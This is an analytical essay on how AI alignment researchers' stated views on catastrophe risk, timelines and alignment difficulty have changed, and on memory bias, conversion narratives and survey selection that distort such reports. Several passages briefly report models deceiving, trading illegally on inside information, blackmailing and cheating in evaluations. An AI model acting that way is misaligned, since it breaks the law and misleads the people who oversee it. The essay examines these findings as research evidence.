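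The 5–8% is also an estimate of the probability of extinction, and Dalrymple doesn't regard the loss of human control as a catastrophe. He tells Vals that keeping recognisably human systems in control of the far future is an "anti-goal" for him. If existential catastrophe is defined to include the loss of human control, his estimate might be far higher, even with the same predictions. Ivan Vendrov, who thinks Dalrymple understands existential risk from AI better than almost anyone, found his change of view "quite strange and under-discussed".

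Adrià Garriga-Alonso's reasons are closer to ordinary experimental evidence. He gave them in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, which he published by late November 2025, a few weeks before he quit his job. He had expected more reinforcement learning to make models pursue goals people don't share. Instead, he writes, they kept getting better at doing what their developers intended, and behaved like "the world's smartest 12-year-old".

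One of Garriga-Alonso's examples is a test by the evaluation group Apollo Research, in which a model acting as a stock trader learns of a coming merger, is pressured by its managers to make money, and trades illegally on the tip. He thinks the model reasonably guessed that its managers wanted the trade, whereas others cite the result as evidence of deception. He notes that instructions strongly forbidding such behaviour reduced it to almost zero, and instructions encouraging it raised it to almost 100%. He also cites an experiment in which training a model against a lie detector that reads its internal activity cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

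He considers the objection that current models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He replies that such models should also be too weak to hide their plans, so thoughts of takeover should appear in the reasoning they write down before acting, and he says they never have. This is a fair reply to the idea that today's models are secretly hostile, but it does less to address the worry that later models, trained differently and much more capable, will develop goals that today's models lack. Transformer also notes that researchers trying to provoke bad behaviour have found blackmail, deception and cheating.

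Garriga-Alonso left a job in speculative alignment research, but his views changed slightly less than that suggests. He wrote that he was "fairly convinced" rather than certain, and that developers should still do all the obvious things for alignment. He wanted other people to work on issues such as animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds and the risk of permanent dictatorship. On his page for MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, he calls alignment "solved for models in the current paradigm" and says the threat is now human conflict, but he still offers to supervise research on aligning future models.

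### Movement towards more worry

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, published *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which divided the route to an AI catastrophe into six steps and multiplied their probabilities. He put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and called the estimate "highly-unstable". The following year he raised it to more than 10%, according to a later summary, *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. This roughly doubled the odds, a much smaller change than Dalrymple's.

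In an essay from the spring of 2023, Carlsmith writes that he had accepted the arguments for years without feeling afraid, and had treated this lack of fear as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. When he tried the latest language models, they surprised him at a gut level, even though he had mostly expected such rapid progress. He concluded that his gut feelings hadn't reflected information he already had, and he now gives gut-level doubts less weight.

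He also explains how far anyone's estimate should be able to move. A person's present probability ought to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Suppose someone at 5% thinks it 60% likely that they will one day be at 10% or higher. That average is then at least

0.6 × 10% = 6%,

so they should be at 6% or more already. In general, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will double. Carlsmith adds that people who think catastrophe unlikely should mostly expect to become calmer as evidence arrives, which makes a long series of increases a warning sign about how they were reasoning.

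He allows an exception for risks that depend on an uncertain event, such as AGI arriving by a given date. Someone who becomes certain that AGI is coming will worry more without thinking it more dangerous, like the researcher whose P(doom) rose only because their timeline shortened. Their estimate could fall again only once they see how the systems behave. A doubling like Carlsmith's therefore doesn't require a new view of alignment.

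*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a later account of the same split between intellectual agreement and feeling. Its writer found Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022 but did little about them, and remained privately sceptical until an incident involving a swarm of OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The writer became involved in AI safety along the way but may not be a researcher, so the account is better evidence of how newcomers come to feel worried than of alignment researchers changing their views.

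### Changed forecasts and a remark with no earlier answer

Several of the most precisely documented changes are about timelines alone. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast that by the end of the year AI agents would be able to succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Less than two months later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she raised that figure to over 100 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours in February and had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once.

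In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but in March she again thought it was about right, while judging a related estimate much too low. Readers can check both estimates against the January post. She has also scored a set of predictions from December 2024. Planned Obsolescence reports that they were too optimistic about benchmark scores and not nearly optimistic enough about AI companies' revenue.

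Other researchers also shortened their timelines at about the same time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its author's probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can automate coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

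Public remarks are much harder to use. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. For years he was known as a more moderate voice than Yudkowsky. According to *What just happened?*, he argued in 2018 that takeoff would be slow, and in 2019 he described more gradual threat models than Yudkowsky's. A listener could easily conclude that he had become far more pessimistic.

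But a fixed belief can produce the same impression. Someone might have believed since 2018 that there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover, most likely between 2027 and 2029. Asked in 2018 about the next three years, they would have said close to zero. Asked the same question in late 2026, they would say nearly 20%, which many people would call high. Their answer would change only because the question covers different years. Christiano's remark is good evidence of what he thought in November 2026, but measuring a change in his view would require an earlier answer from him about the same event over the same calendar years, and a number in place of the word "high".

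### Changed judgements of the field, and changed jobs

*What just happened?* describes a change of mind mainly about people and institutions. The author was once reluctant to see anyone criticise OpenAI. By 2026 they had come to believe that alignment researchers had helped the leading companies race towards AGI by accepting almost any argument for building stronger models. They say they aren't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because that would take forecasting they can't do reliably. They are confident that people who keep producing the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't have great power.

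The author is also now excited about using a theory of intelligence to align the neural networks that companies are building anyway. MIRI was interested in the same kind of theory in 2015, but hoped to use it to build an aligned AGI from scratch. Someone could hold all of the author's opinions with either a high or a low P(doom).

Researchers can also leave a job without changing their views. In *Reflections on AISI*, from May 2026, Geoffrey Irving announces that he is leaving the UK's AI Security Institute for family reasons and will start a nonprofit for alignment research. He writes that his reasons for joining still hold, including that technical safety research is progressing too slowly. An earlier post, *I'm leaving AI alignment*, is by someone who spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher and gave up around 2020. The author mainly needed funding, and urges readers not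 to follow.

Researchers whose views have changed little seldom write essays about it, though journalists sometimes ask them. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods for using weaker AI to supervise stronger AI had worked better than he expected. He still thinks that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Hubinger says that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial problem and that nobody has yet seen how well current methods will work for it. Yudkowsky still fears that there won't be enough time to learn from failures. All three have seen the same models as Garriga-Alonso, so they disagree with him mostly about how much people can learn from those models about superhuman ones.

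### The accounts by direction

The table sorts the main accounts by what changed and whether the person became more or less worried about catastrophe.

| Account | Written | What changed | Worry | Main stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan | Early 2024 | P(doom), threat model, timeline, research programme | Less | Success of larger models, growth of the field, hope for governance |
| Jenner | Early 2024 | Threat model, research programme | About the same | Research experience |
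| Turner | 2024 | Threat model | Less | Flaws in old arguments |
| Garriga-Alonso | By November 2025 | Alignment difficulty, then job | Less | Good behaviour of current models |
| Dalrymple | Early 2026 | Probability of extinction, alignment difficulty | Less | Conversations with language models |
| Carlsmith | 2021 to 2023 | P(doom), trust in his gut | More | Seeing expected progress happen |
| Cotra | March 2026 | Forecast of software ability | Not the subject | Results of Claude Opus 4.6 |
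| *What just happened?* | 2026 | Judgement of colleagues and companies, research programme | Not the subject | Companies' use of alignment research |
| Irving | May 2026 | Employer | No sign of change | Family |

Four of the nine researchers became less worried, one became more worried, two stayed about the same, and two wrote about something else. These counts are not a reliable guide to the field, because nobody sampled these researchers, and people with little change to report rarely publish retrospectives. The counts are more useful for showing how many different things "changed" can mean. Only Dalrymple and Carlsmith have probability estimates of catastrophe made at two dates, and their estimates moved in opposite directions.

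Dalrymple is the strongest example of a conversion, because he changed a main belief by a very large amount and gave reasons. Chan and Turner probably qualify too, although neither gives figures. Garriga-Alonso may qualify, but his essay says much more about his current beliefs than his earlier ones. Comparing it with his earlier interview for *Big Picture AI Safety* would help settle this. Carlsmith's doubling is too small to count as a conversion on its own.

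### Conversion stories as a genre

James Beckford concluded in *Accounting for Conversion* (1978) that religious converts learn from their group what a proper conversion sounds like, and tell their own stories accordingly. He had interviewed Jehovah's Witnesses in Britain, who seldom described a sudden experience of God. They described steady progress through reading and study, which is also how their organisation teaches that people reach the truth. Beckford therefore questioned sociologists' earlier practice of treating converts' stories as fairly direct evidence of why people convert.

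David Snow and Richard Machalek took this further in *The Convert as a Social Type* (1983), arguing that converts can be recognised by how they talk. Converts retell their past to fit their new position, often describing what once seemed normal as error or blindness. They explain many different events by one cause, resist comparisons between their belief and other people's, and act as converts in every part of life. On this account, even a sincere convert describes the past in terms of their present beliefs.

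Alignment researchers also conventionally describe a change of mind as an "update" on evidence, by a stated amount, and earn credit for admitting mistakes. Readers thanked Jenner for keeping track of his changes, and Carlsmith recommends saying "oops". A researcher who changed her mind because she was lonely, or tired of being frightened, would have trouble fitting that into a list of updates. Nearly all these writers cite arguments and evidence, but this is weak evidence that arguments and evidence changed their minds.

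Present-day vocabulary is easy to find in these retrospectives. When Dalrymple describes what he thought in 2012 that minds would be drawn towards, he adds "epiplexity", a mathematical idea that other researchers developed only recently, and says openly that he is adding it. *What just happened?* groups colleagues from the 2010s under "pragmatic alignment", a label its author coined. It also describes the author's younger self as "sycophantic" for a reluctance to criticise OpenAI that the author might have called tact at the time.

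One commenter wrote that nearly all of Jenner's changes of view are what one would predict of someone trying to fit in better with a pleasant group that works together on AI risk. The commenter argued that small steps, useful experiments and a range of possible outcomes all make cooperation more motivating than waiting for one brilliant idea. Jenner agreed that he had moved towards the views of people around him and couldn't fully separate their arguments from a wish to belong, but he said the same was true of his old views. He had picked up from his group the idea that the outcome would be either extinction or utopia, without examining it, and was very surprised when he first read Christiano arguing against it.

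The comparison with religious converts has limits. Snow and Machalek's converts tend to explain everything by one cause, whereas Chan and Jenner each give several causes, leave some questions open and keep parts of their old views. Turner's retrospective and *What just happened?* are closer to the converts' accounts, since each traces many of the field's errors to a few basic mistakes. That doesn't by itself make them wrong, because a field can make a few basic mistakes, and a retrospective can follow a convention and still be true, much as a scientific paper can leave out false starts without inventing its results. But the convention does give readers a reason to look for evidence outside the retrospective.

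### Public reasons and anonymous numbers

A defender of these essays could reply that they are still better evidence than an anonymous 20% in a survey, because the researchers sign them, give reasons, and have to answer to people who remember what they used to say. Alfour could press Dalrymple about his conversations with language models, and commenters could challenge Turner's version of the counting argument. Readers can also find mistakes in an essay, whereas a survey respondent who misread the question will usually never find out. Cotra's readers can follow her arithmetic and see that she applied a rule of two doublings a year when the most recent trend was faster, and that she counted from January when she should have counted from the model's release in November.

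Public retrospectives are a good way to learn what a particular person thinks and why. Carlsmith's 2021 report, Turner's theorems and Cotra's January forecast all date from before the three changed their minds, so readers don't have to rely entirely on their word for what they used to think. Much of what Chan says about 2018 has no such record and depends on memory. Readers can also judge whether a stated reason is good, but they can't check whether it caused the change of view. Turner's objection to counting functions, for example, would be just as strong if he had thought of it after becoming more optimistic.

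Signing an essay can also make its writer less candid. Chan removed some of his beliefs about the leading AI companies from the public version of his. When a reader asked why, he said he didn't want to risk annoying METR, where he worked, without first checking with its communications staff. Opinions of the companies could easily affect how likely someone thinks catastrophe is, so the omission may hide part of the reason for his lower P(doom). An anonymous questionnaire could have collected those beliefs. Nine essays, however candid, also can't establish how common each kind of change is among the field's thousand or so members. That would take a survey that asked everyone, including people with no change to report.

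## Memory, hindsight and dated records

In August 2020, 69% of the respondents to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (about 52 people, if all 75 answered the question) reported that they had lowered their estimate of the superintelligence scenario's probability since their first year in AI safety or governance. No other survey result comes as close to showing that individual alignment researchers changed their minds, because each respondent compared their own views at two dates. But Clarke and colleagues had no first-year answers, so respondents had to rely on memory. The published result also gives only the direction of the change, so a fall from 90% to 10% counts the same as a fall from 12% to 10%.

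### A smaller share of a larger total

Because respondents answered on the assumption that a catastrophe had happened, each estimate was a share of their total risk, and a share can fall because the rest of the total has grown. Suppose that in her first year a researcher gives the superintelligence scenario an 18% chance, and AI catastrophes of every kind a 20% chance. The scenario's share is

18% ÷ 20% = 90%.

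She then reads about war and misuse and raises the total to 60%, without changing her mind about superintelligence. The share is now

18% ÷ 60% = 30%.

She can truthfully report that her estimate has fallen by 60 points, although she is as worried about superintelligence as before and three times as worried about AI in general. Conversely, if her 18% had dropped to 9% and the total from 20% to 10%, she would be half as worried about superintelligence, but the share would still be 90%.

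Clarke and colleagues give a version of this warning themselves. They write that respondents may now think other scenarios relatively more likely to happen first, and may not find a fast takeoff any less plausible than they used to. The word "first" matters, because it means that even an absolute estimate could fall without a new view of superintelligence. Say a researcher thinks a superintelligent system has an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing else does so earlier. If she comes to believe there is a 40% chance that a war gets there before it, her estimate for the superintelligence scenario becomes

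0.6 × 18% = 10.8%.

The history of the field makes this explanation quite likely for many respondents. According to Clarke and colleagues, almost all the scenarios other than superintelligence became prominent only in the four years or so before the survey. Someone who joined the field in 2014 would have found one scenario described at length and hardly any alternatives, so they would have had little choice but to put most of their probability on it. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* concludes from the survey that researchers' concerns "have diversified a lot", which fits a growing list of worries at least as well as a loss of belief in the superintelligence scenario.

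The total was also larger than some respondents may have realised. In the LessWrong comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader pointed out that the definition of an AI catastrophe seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented, if anyone had built one. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. A researcher who had never thought of the absence of AI as an AI risk would have had to enlarge the total to accept the definition, which would have reduced the superintelligence scenario's share.

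Chance is unlikely to explain this result. If each of the 75 respondents had been as likely as not to report a fall, 52 or more would have done so in fewer than one survey in a thousand. But in *Lessons learned running the Survey on AI existential risk*, Clarke (2021) says the team had not written down its hypotheses or methods of analysis beforehand, which he considers a reason to be somewhat more sceptical of its conclusions. He also thinks many of the questions relied on concepts that were too vague, so people may have answered different questions without anyone noticing. About ten people had tested the questionnaire by talking through it aloud, and they couldn't agree even on whether the scenarios should exclude one another. A respondent might have reported a fall only because they had accepted "the *Superintelligence* argument" in some broad sense in their first year and then read the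 survey's much narrower description in 2020.

### How people misremember their opinions

Psychologists have tested people's memory of their own opinions by recording the opinions first. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) had Israeli students estimate the probability of outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates. Most students overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not. About 67% showed this bias when asked within a couple of weeks, and 84% when asked after three to six months. A researcher who now remembers expecting language models to follow instructions is in much the same position as those students, except that several years have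 passed instead of a few months.

People also misremember opinions that no event has proved right or wrong. George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) surveyed American high school students on about 30 issues, including busing children to schools outside their own area to reduce racial segregation. One or two weeks later, they formed discussion groups of three students who agreed about busing. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued persuasively for the other side using prepared arguments. Most of the students who had opposed busing came to support it.

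Goethals and Reckman then asked all the students to recall their original answers, and reminded them that the researchers had those answers and would check. Students who had not been through a discussion remembered accurately. Those who had been persuaded remembered an opinion close to their new one, and the original supporters of busing remembered, on average, having opposed it. None of them said that the discussion had changed their mind. If alignment researchers are similar, some of those whose views changed most completely will not write about the change.

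Gregory Markus (1986) found the same tendency in an American panel of about 1,100 people who had finished high school in 1965 and about 900 of their parents. In 1973 they gave their opinions on issues such as the rights of the accused and the legalisation of marijuana. In 1982 they answered the same questions again and tried to recall their 1973 answers. On the specific issues, the answers they recalled were closer to their 1982 opinions than to their actual 1973 answers. The parents claimed more stable opinions than their children did, although the parents' opinions had changed more. They seem to have relied on the common belief that older people rarely change their views.

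Michael Ross (1989) proposed an explanation for errors in both directions. When people can't retrieve an old opinion, they start from their present one and consider whether they are likely to have changed. They remember the old view as too similar to the new one if they expect stability, and as too different if they expect change. His best evidence for the second kind of error came from an experiment with Michael Conway (1984), which randomly assigned students to a study skills course or its waiting list. The course did not improve their grades, but students who had taken it remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, presumably because they assumed that a course must have helped. Students on the waiting list showed no such bias.

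The direction of the error therefore depends on how people see themselves. An alignment researcher might have had a P(doom) of 50% in 2018 and 20% now. If she sees herself as a steady thinker proved right by events, she may remember 25% and report almost no change. If she sees herself as having escaped a doomsday mindset, she may instead remember 80% and report a fall of 60 points, twice the real one. Either account would earn her respect from other alignment researchers, who admire both foresight and admitting mistakes. So readers can't correct retrospectives by assuming that they all exaggerate change or all understate it.

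The 69% could be too high or too low for the same reason. By 2020, critics had attacked the superintelligence scenario for several years. A respondent who believed the field had moved on from it might have assumed that their own view had changed too, while another might have felt that they had always had doubts. But the figure is more reliable than an average of remembered probabilities would be, because respondents only had to get the direction right. Someone who went from 50% to 10%, but remembers starting at 30%, still correctly reports a fall.

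Alignment researchers may also remember their past views better than high school students do. Students filling in a questionnaire had little reason to memorise their answers, whereas a researcher may have spent years defending a position in public. But someone who has explained their intellectual history many times may mostly remember the explanation rather than what they believed at the time.

### A view held all along

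One LessWrong contributor noticed this hindsight error in their own thinking. They had wondered why people with years of experience in AI safety were becoming more optimistic just because training from human feedback still worked. They thought it had been obvious three years earlier that this training would seem to work for quite a while and that the danger would come later. Others replied with predictions from 2022 that had held up badly, such as that models would learn to hide their real reasoning in a kind of code. When someone asked whether they had really given the method no chance of failing by then, the contributor said they had given it some chance, but hadn't written down a number and couldn't reconstruct one.

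The contributor conceded that the evidence had counted against some 2022 views more strongly than they had thought. They said that people stop thinking about views as evidence goes against them, and then feel as if they had held the surviving view all along. This differs slightly from the error of Fischhoff and Beyth's students, who misremembered numbers. The contributor had forgotten which other possibilities once seemed reasonable, so the surviving one looked more obvious in retrospect than it had been. They still thought many people were making too much of the evidence, and the person who had listed the failed predictions also put the whole update at only about one bit, a doubling or halving of the odds.

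### Christiano and Barnett on the field's old beliefs

One remedy is to check what people wrote at the time, as several alignment researchers tried to do in December 2023 in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, a feedback thread about the forum. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting and had joined the forum's alignment discussions in 2019, complained that people now forgot or dismissed what they had assumed the problem was back then. He thought some played these assumptions down deliberately to make the field's record look better. His example was a 2019 blog post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov about household robots that damage things because nobody told them not to. Barnett predicted that if someone built a robot between 2024 and 2029 that cleaned a room well, broke no vases and let its owner switch it off, many LessWrong readers would say they had never considered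 this the hard part.

Paul Christiano replied with a summary of what he had believed from 2014 to 2020, linked to his writing from those years, and invited readers to judge for themselves. He recalled expecting AI systems to become good at predicting what people would approve of long before they became dangerous. He had mainly worried about plans too clever for humans to assess and systems that behave well until they are in a position to stop. He acknowledged that he had wrongly expected reinforcement learning on long tasks to take up most of the computing power used in training, and said he had become more optimistic about alignment when it didn't. He asked readers to send him any old passages that contradicted this account, and added that his reading of his own history was bound to be biased.

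Readers can check most, but not all, of this summary against his posts. Christiano says that by 2017 he expected training from human feedback to work well with language models, and that this showed in his choice of research and in conversations inside OpenAI, but not clearly in his public writing. He also quotes forecasts he shared with others in autumn 2018. They gave a 7.5% chance that AI trained on short tasks with human feedback or similar signals would transform the world by 2028. They gave another 7.5% chance that such training would by then have produced models smart enough to do so, but that engineering problems would delay the effects by five to ten years. Their dates and numbers make these forecasts unusually good evidence, but only for the people who saw them in 2018.

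They also show that his change of mind was smaller than "I was wrong" might suggest. He had considered something like today's language models a real possibility, though not the most likely one. About a year after his reply, a reader asked whether he still thought he had been wrong, now that companies were using much more reinforcement learning to make models that reason at length. His judgement that he had been mistaken dates from 2023, and someone checking the same forecasts a year or two later might find them more accurate.

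Shah, who also joined the discussion, gave a history of his own views, citing a post from December 2018 and a conversation from August 2019. He warned that his account made the process look much tidier than it had been. He also advised against treating papers and posts for machine learning researchers as full statements of belief. Authors often leave their real motives out of conference papers because reviewers might object. He had heard second-hand of a reviewer who found a paper technically sound but wanted to reject it because it was motivated by the safety of AGI, which the reviewer didn't believe in. A dated record shows what someone chose to tell a particular audience, and in 2019 an alignment researcher trying to publish had good reason to write about household robots instead of superintelligence.

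Participants could disagree about what an old text showed even when they were reading the same words. One cited an old comment about a method for stopping robots from breaking vases. The commenter had argued that the method might help with housecleaning robots but would probably stop helping somewhere on the way to superintelligence. The participant took this as proof that people had distinguished the easy problem from the hard one years ago. Barnett replied that the commenter had only asked for methods that would keep working on more capable systems, and had never predicted that a well-behaved robot would be easy to build. His reading seems slightly better, since arguing that a solution won't be enough is different from expecting to find it easily. But the commenter gave no probability for either claim, so the comment is consistent with both readings.

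A dated record can also support someone's claim to have known something all along. In the same thread, Alex Turner complained that people kept telling him they had already understood his point that training a system with rewards doesn't make it want the rewards. Barnett, who had just accused others of rewriting history, then cited his own December 2019 post, which made a similar argument.

### What MIRI's researchers remember and what they wrote

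Barnett (2023), *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, is the most thorough comparison of a remembered position with its original texts. After GPT-4's release, several people suggested that MIRI's researchers should be more optimistic, because a model that understands ordinary requests and mostly does what people mean is very unlike the disastrously literal genies in MIRI's older writing. In Barnett's paraphrase, Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleague Nate Soares replied that critics had misunderstood the argument, and that MIRI had never expected an AI to have trouble understanding human values, only to have no reason to care about them. Soares wrote that, as far as he could recall, people used to argue that an AI would of course work out what humans value, and that "the hard bit is in making it care".

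Barnett replies that this leaves out a problem. He separates three things that developers might need:

1. Understanding: the AI knows what people value.
2. Specification: people have a procedure that tells them how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could.
3. Motivation: the AI tries to bring about outcomes that are good by this standard.

An AI could understand human values perfectly and still be useless for specifying them, because it might lie about them or refuse to answer. Barnett agrees that MIRI never doubted that an AI could understand human values. He asks whether its researchers used to think that specifying those values was hard, in addition to getting an AI to care about them.

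Texts from 2007 to 2017 suggest that alignment researchers were concerned about instructions that fail to capture what somebody wants. In Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and a magical device throws her out of it. Yudkowsky writes that the person "failed to ask for what you really wanted". In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk a year later, he discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, and explained that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

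The texts also contain the argument that MIRI's researchers remember. MIRI's technical agenda states that it is not enough for a system to be smart enough to figure out the intended goals, because its designers must also build it to pursue them. Soares's 2017 talk likewise names both problems as critical work. The researchers' memory is therefore accurate about understanding and motivation but incomplete about specification. GPT-4 can tell people in plain language which outcomes are good, with roughly the judgement of an ordinary person, so Barnett seems right that it made specification look easier than MIRI had suggested.

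Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, which likely explains the old view. Barnett guesses that they expected machines to understand language only just before AGI, when it would be too late to use that understanding for alignment. If so, it would have been reasonable to worry about specification in 2016 and to worry less in 2023.

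None of this shows how far MIRI's researchers should have moved, because none of the passages gives a probability. Suppose that in 2016 someone thought specification had a 50% chance of failing and motivation an 80% chance, independently of each other, and that either failure would be fatal. The chance of disaster would be

1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 90%.

If GPT-4 then convinced them that specification was completely solved, the chance would still be 80%. They would have lost one of their two reasons for pessimism but stayed nearly as pessimistic, and they could easily forget later that they had had two. Someone who had considered specification the main problem should have lowered their estimate much more.

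MIRI's researchers could also defend their memory by saying they had always meant a stricter standard. A superintelligent system searching for outcomes that score well might find and exploit every flaw in an ordinary person's judgement, so GPT-4's judgement wouldn't be enough. Barnett answers that Yudkowsky, in the 2007 essay, describes the necessary judgements as ones the wisher's own brain would make. That is a fair reading, but Yudkowsky did not say in the essay how reliable the procedure would have to be, so readers can't settle the matter by rereading it.

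In May 2024 Yudkowsky responded to the argument about the essay by adding a note at the top, saying that its central example isn't about AI. He wrote that the essay's point is the complexity of human values, which affects how much developers must get a superintelligence to want, not what it could understand. One reviewer of Barnett's post found it implausible that the essay wasn't a parable about AI. Whatever Yudkowsky meant in 2007, he dated the note and left the original text below it, so readers can still distinguish what he wrote then from his later interpretation.

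A comment under Barnett's post argues that someone who read Yudkowsky's essays in 2024 knows their contents better than someone who read them in 2008 and relies on memory. The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky, who wrote them even earlier. The reviewer who doubted the note could easily recall changing their mind as a teenager but, now in their forties, had trouble thinking of major changes from their twenties and thirties. They suspected that there had been more and that they were forgetting them in the same way.

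Barnett's post tried to establish what other people had claimed, but its own meaning became the subject of a long argument. Many readers thought he was accusing MIRI of thinking AI wouldn't understand human values, and the post now opens with a warning that he is not. A year later he stood by the content but wrote that he had been careless with his language. Researchers in 2023 misread a post that was a few weeks old, even though its author was there to correct them, so confident readings of fifteen-year-old essays deserve some doubt.

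### Choosing the passages, and forecasts with numbers

Barnett also had to choose which passages to quote, as does anyone making such a comparison. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) uses examples from Yudkowsky's past to argue that people should defer less to his views on AI risk. Its author later explained that the examples came from a few years earlier, when he had read a lot of old papers, posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the community and had come away thinking that Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realised. He agreed that this process was relevant to how representative the examples were, and that he had not described it in the post. If a person made 40 predictions and got 10 badly wrong, a list of only those 10 would make their record look much worse than it is, and a list of 10 others would make it look much better, even if every quotation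 were accurate. The best protection is to pick the texts by a rule before reading them, such as every post that a researcher published in a given year.

A few old forecasts are precise enough to need little interpretation. In a discussion MIRI published in late 2021, Christiano gave a probability of about 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that by 2025 AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary school students. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their systems had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

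Now that the result is known, it would be easy to remember that Yudkowsky predicted it and Christiano ruled it out. The numbers show that both thought it unlikely and that they differed by about a factor of two. One standard way to score forecasts compares the probabilities that two people gave to what actually happened. By this measure Yudkowsky beat Christiano by log₂(16/8), or one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have beaten him by log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits, so the forecast was always going to tell people more if the unlikely thing happened. (Yudkowsky gave only a minimum, so his real lead could be larger.)

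Turner recalled the exchange in the 2023 thread as "some random bet" about an Olympiad challenge, and thought it weak and unrelated to existential risk. He had a point, because the two forecasts are about mathematics, not alignment. The forecasts that researchers can score most easily tend to be about capabilities, where someone else runs a contest and announces the result. Most of the claimed changes of view were about alignment difficulty, where the old record consists mainly of essays and parables like the one about the burning building.

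## Who answers, who writes and who leaves

Answers describe only the people who gave them, even if those people are honest and have perfect memories. Researchers can drop out of the evidence on changes of mind at four points, and those who drop out at each point probably differ from those who remain.

1. Joining the field. Worried people have more reason to join, so alignment researchers are more worried than AI researchers in general. People who became worried before they joined count as newcomers, which hides some conversions towards worry.
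2. Answering a survey. People who think the subject important are more likely to answer, which tends to raise the reported level of worry. This could make changes of mind look either more or less common.
3. Publishing an account. People whose views changed a lot have more to write about, so published accounts make conversion look more common than it is.
4. Staying in the field. People who stop worrying have a reason to leave, and so do people who lose hope, so surveys of current members make conversion look rarer than it is.

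### Worry as a reason to join

The audience at the Harvard University event on AI risk was selected only by choosing to attend. Before the conversation began, their median answer about extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. AI Impacts' 2023 respondents had given a median of 5% to a very similar question. Self-selection explains only part of the gap, because the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges to choose from, and asked more than two years later. Estimates also differ between kinds of expert. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields gave around a 20% chance of existential catastrophe, while people in ordinary technical research gave around 7%.

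Some researchers join the field for reasons besides worry. Irpan (2024), a roboticist who moved to safety research at Google DeepMind, partly wanted a change of work. He likes "wading into, but not diving into" the AI safety community, and has no account on the forum LessWrong. Nearly all the respondents to AE Studio's 2024 survey came through a LessWrong post, so researchers like Irpan were probably less likely to hear about the survey.

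Worry about AI probably matters less to joining the field than it used to. In 2015, someone had to be quite worried to join a few dozen people working on a problem that most of their colleagues thought was science fiction. By 2025, people could join a large company's safety team for the same reasons they take other technical jobs. This change would lower the field's average level of worry through turnover alone. If worry had mattered equally at every date, it would have raised the average without creating a trend.

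Selection at entry also affects the direction of the changes that surveys can find, because the people with the most room to become more worried are still outside the field. Someone who thought the risk absurd in 2019, changed their mind because of GPT-4 and took a safety job in 2024 would not have been included in a 2020 survey of alignment researchers, so resurveying its respondents would miss their conversion.

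The people who did join may also have done so when their worry was unusually high, and regression to the mean would then lower it. Suppose people's estimates for the superintelligence scenario vary at random among 10%, 30% and 50%, and each person joins the field only in a year when theirs is at 50%. A few years later, a third of them would be at 50% again, and the other two thirds would truthfully report a lower estimate than in their first year. Nobody would report a higher one, and none of them would have learned anything. Real estimates are steadier than this, so regression to the mean could explain only some of the 69% who reported such a fall in August 2020.

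### Bounds on the 69%

The 69% were 52 of the 75 respondents, if all of them answered the question, and nobody knows what the other 60 people invited would have said. If none of them had lowered their estimate, the share among all 135 was

52 ÷ 135 = 39%.

If all 60 had lowered it, the share was

(52 + 60) ÷ 135 = 83%.

The range is 44 points wide because 44% of the people invited didn't reply. Inviting ten times as many people would have narrowed it only if a larger share had replied. If ten of the 75 respondents skipped this question, the 69% were only 45 people, and the range widens to between 33% and 85%.

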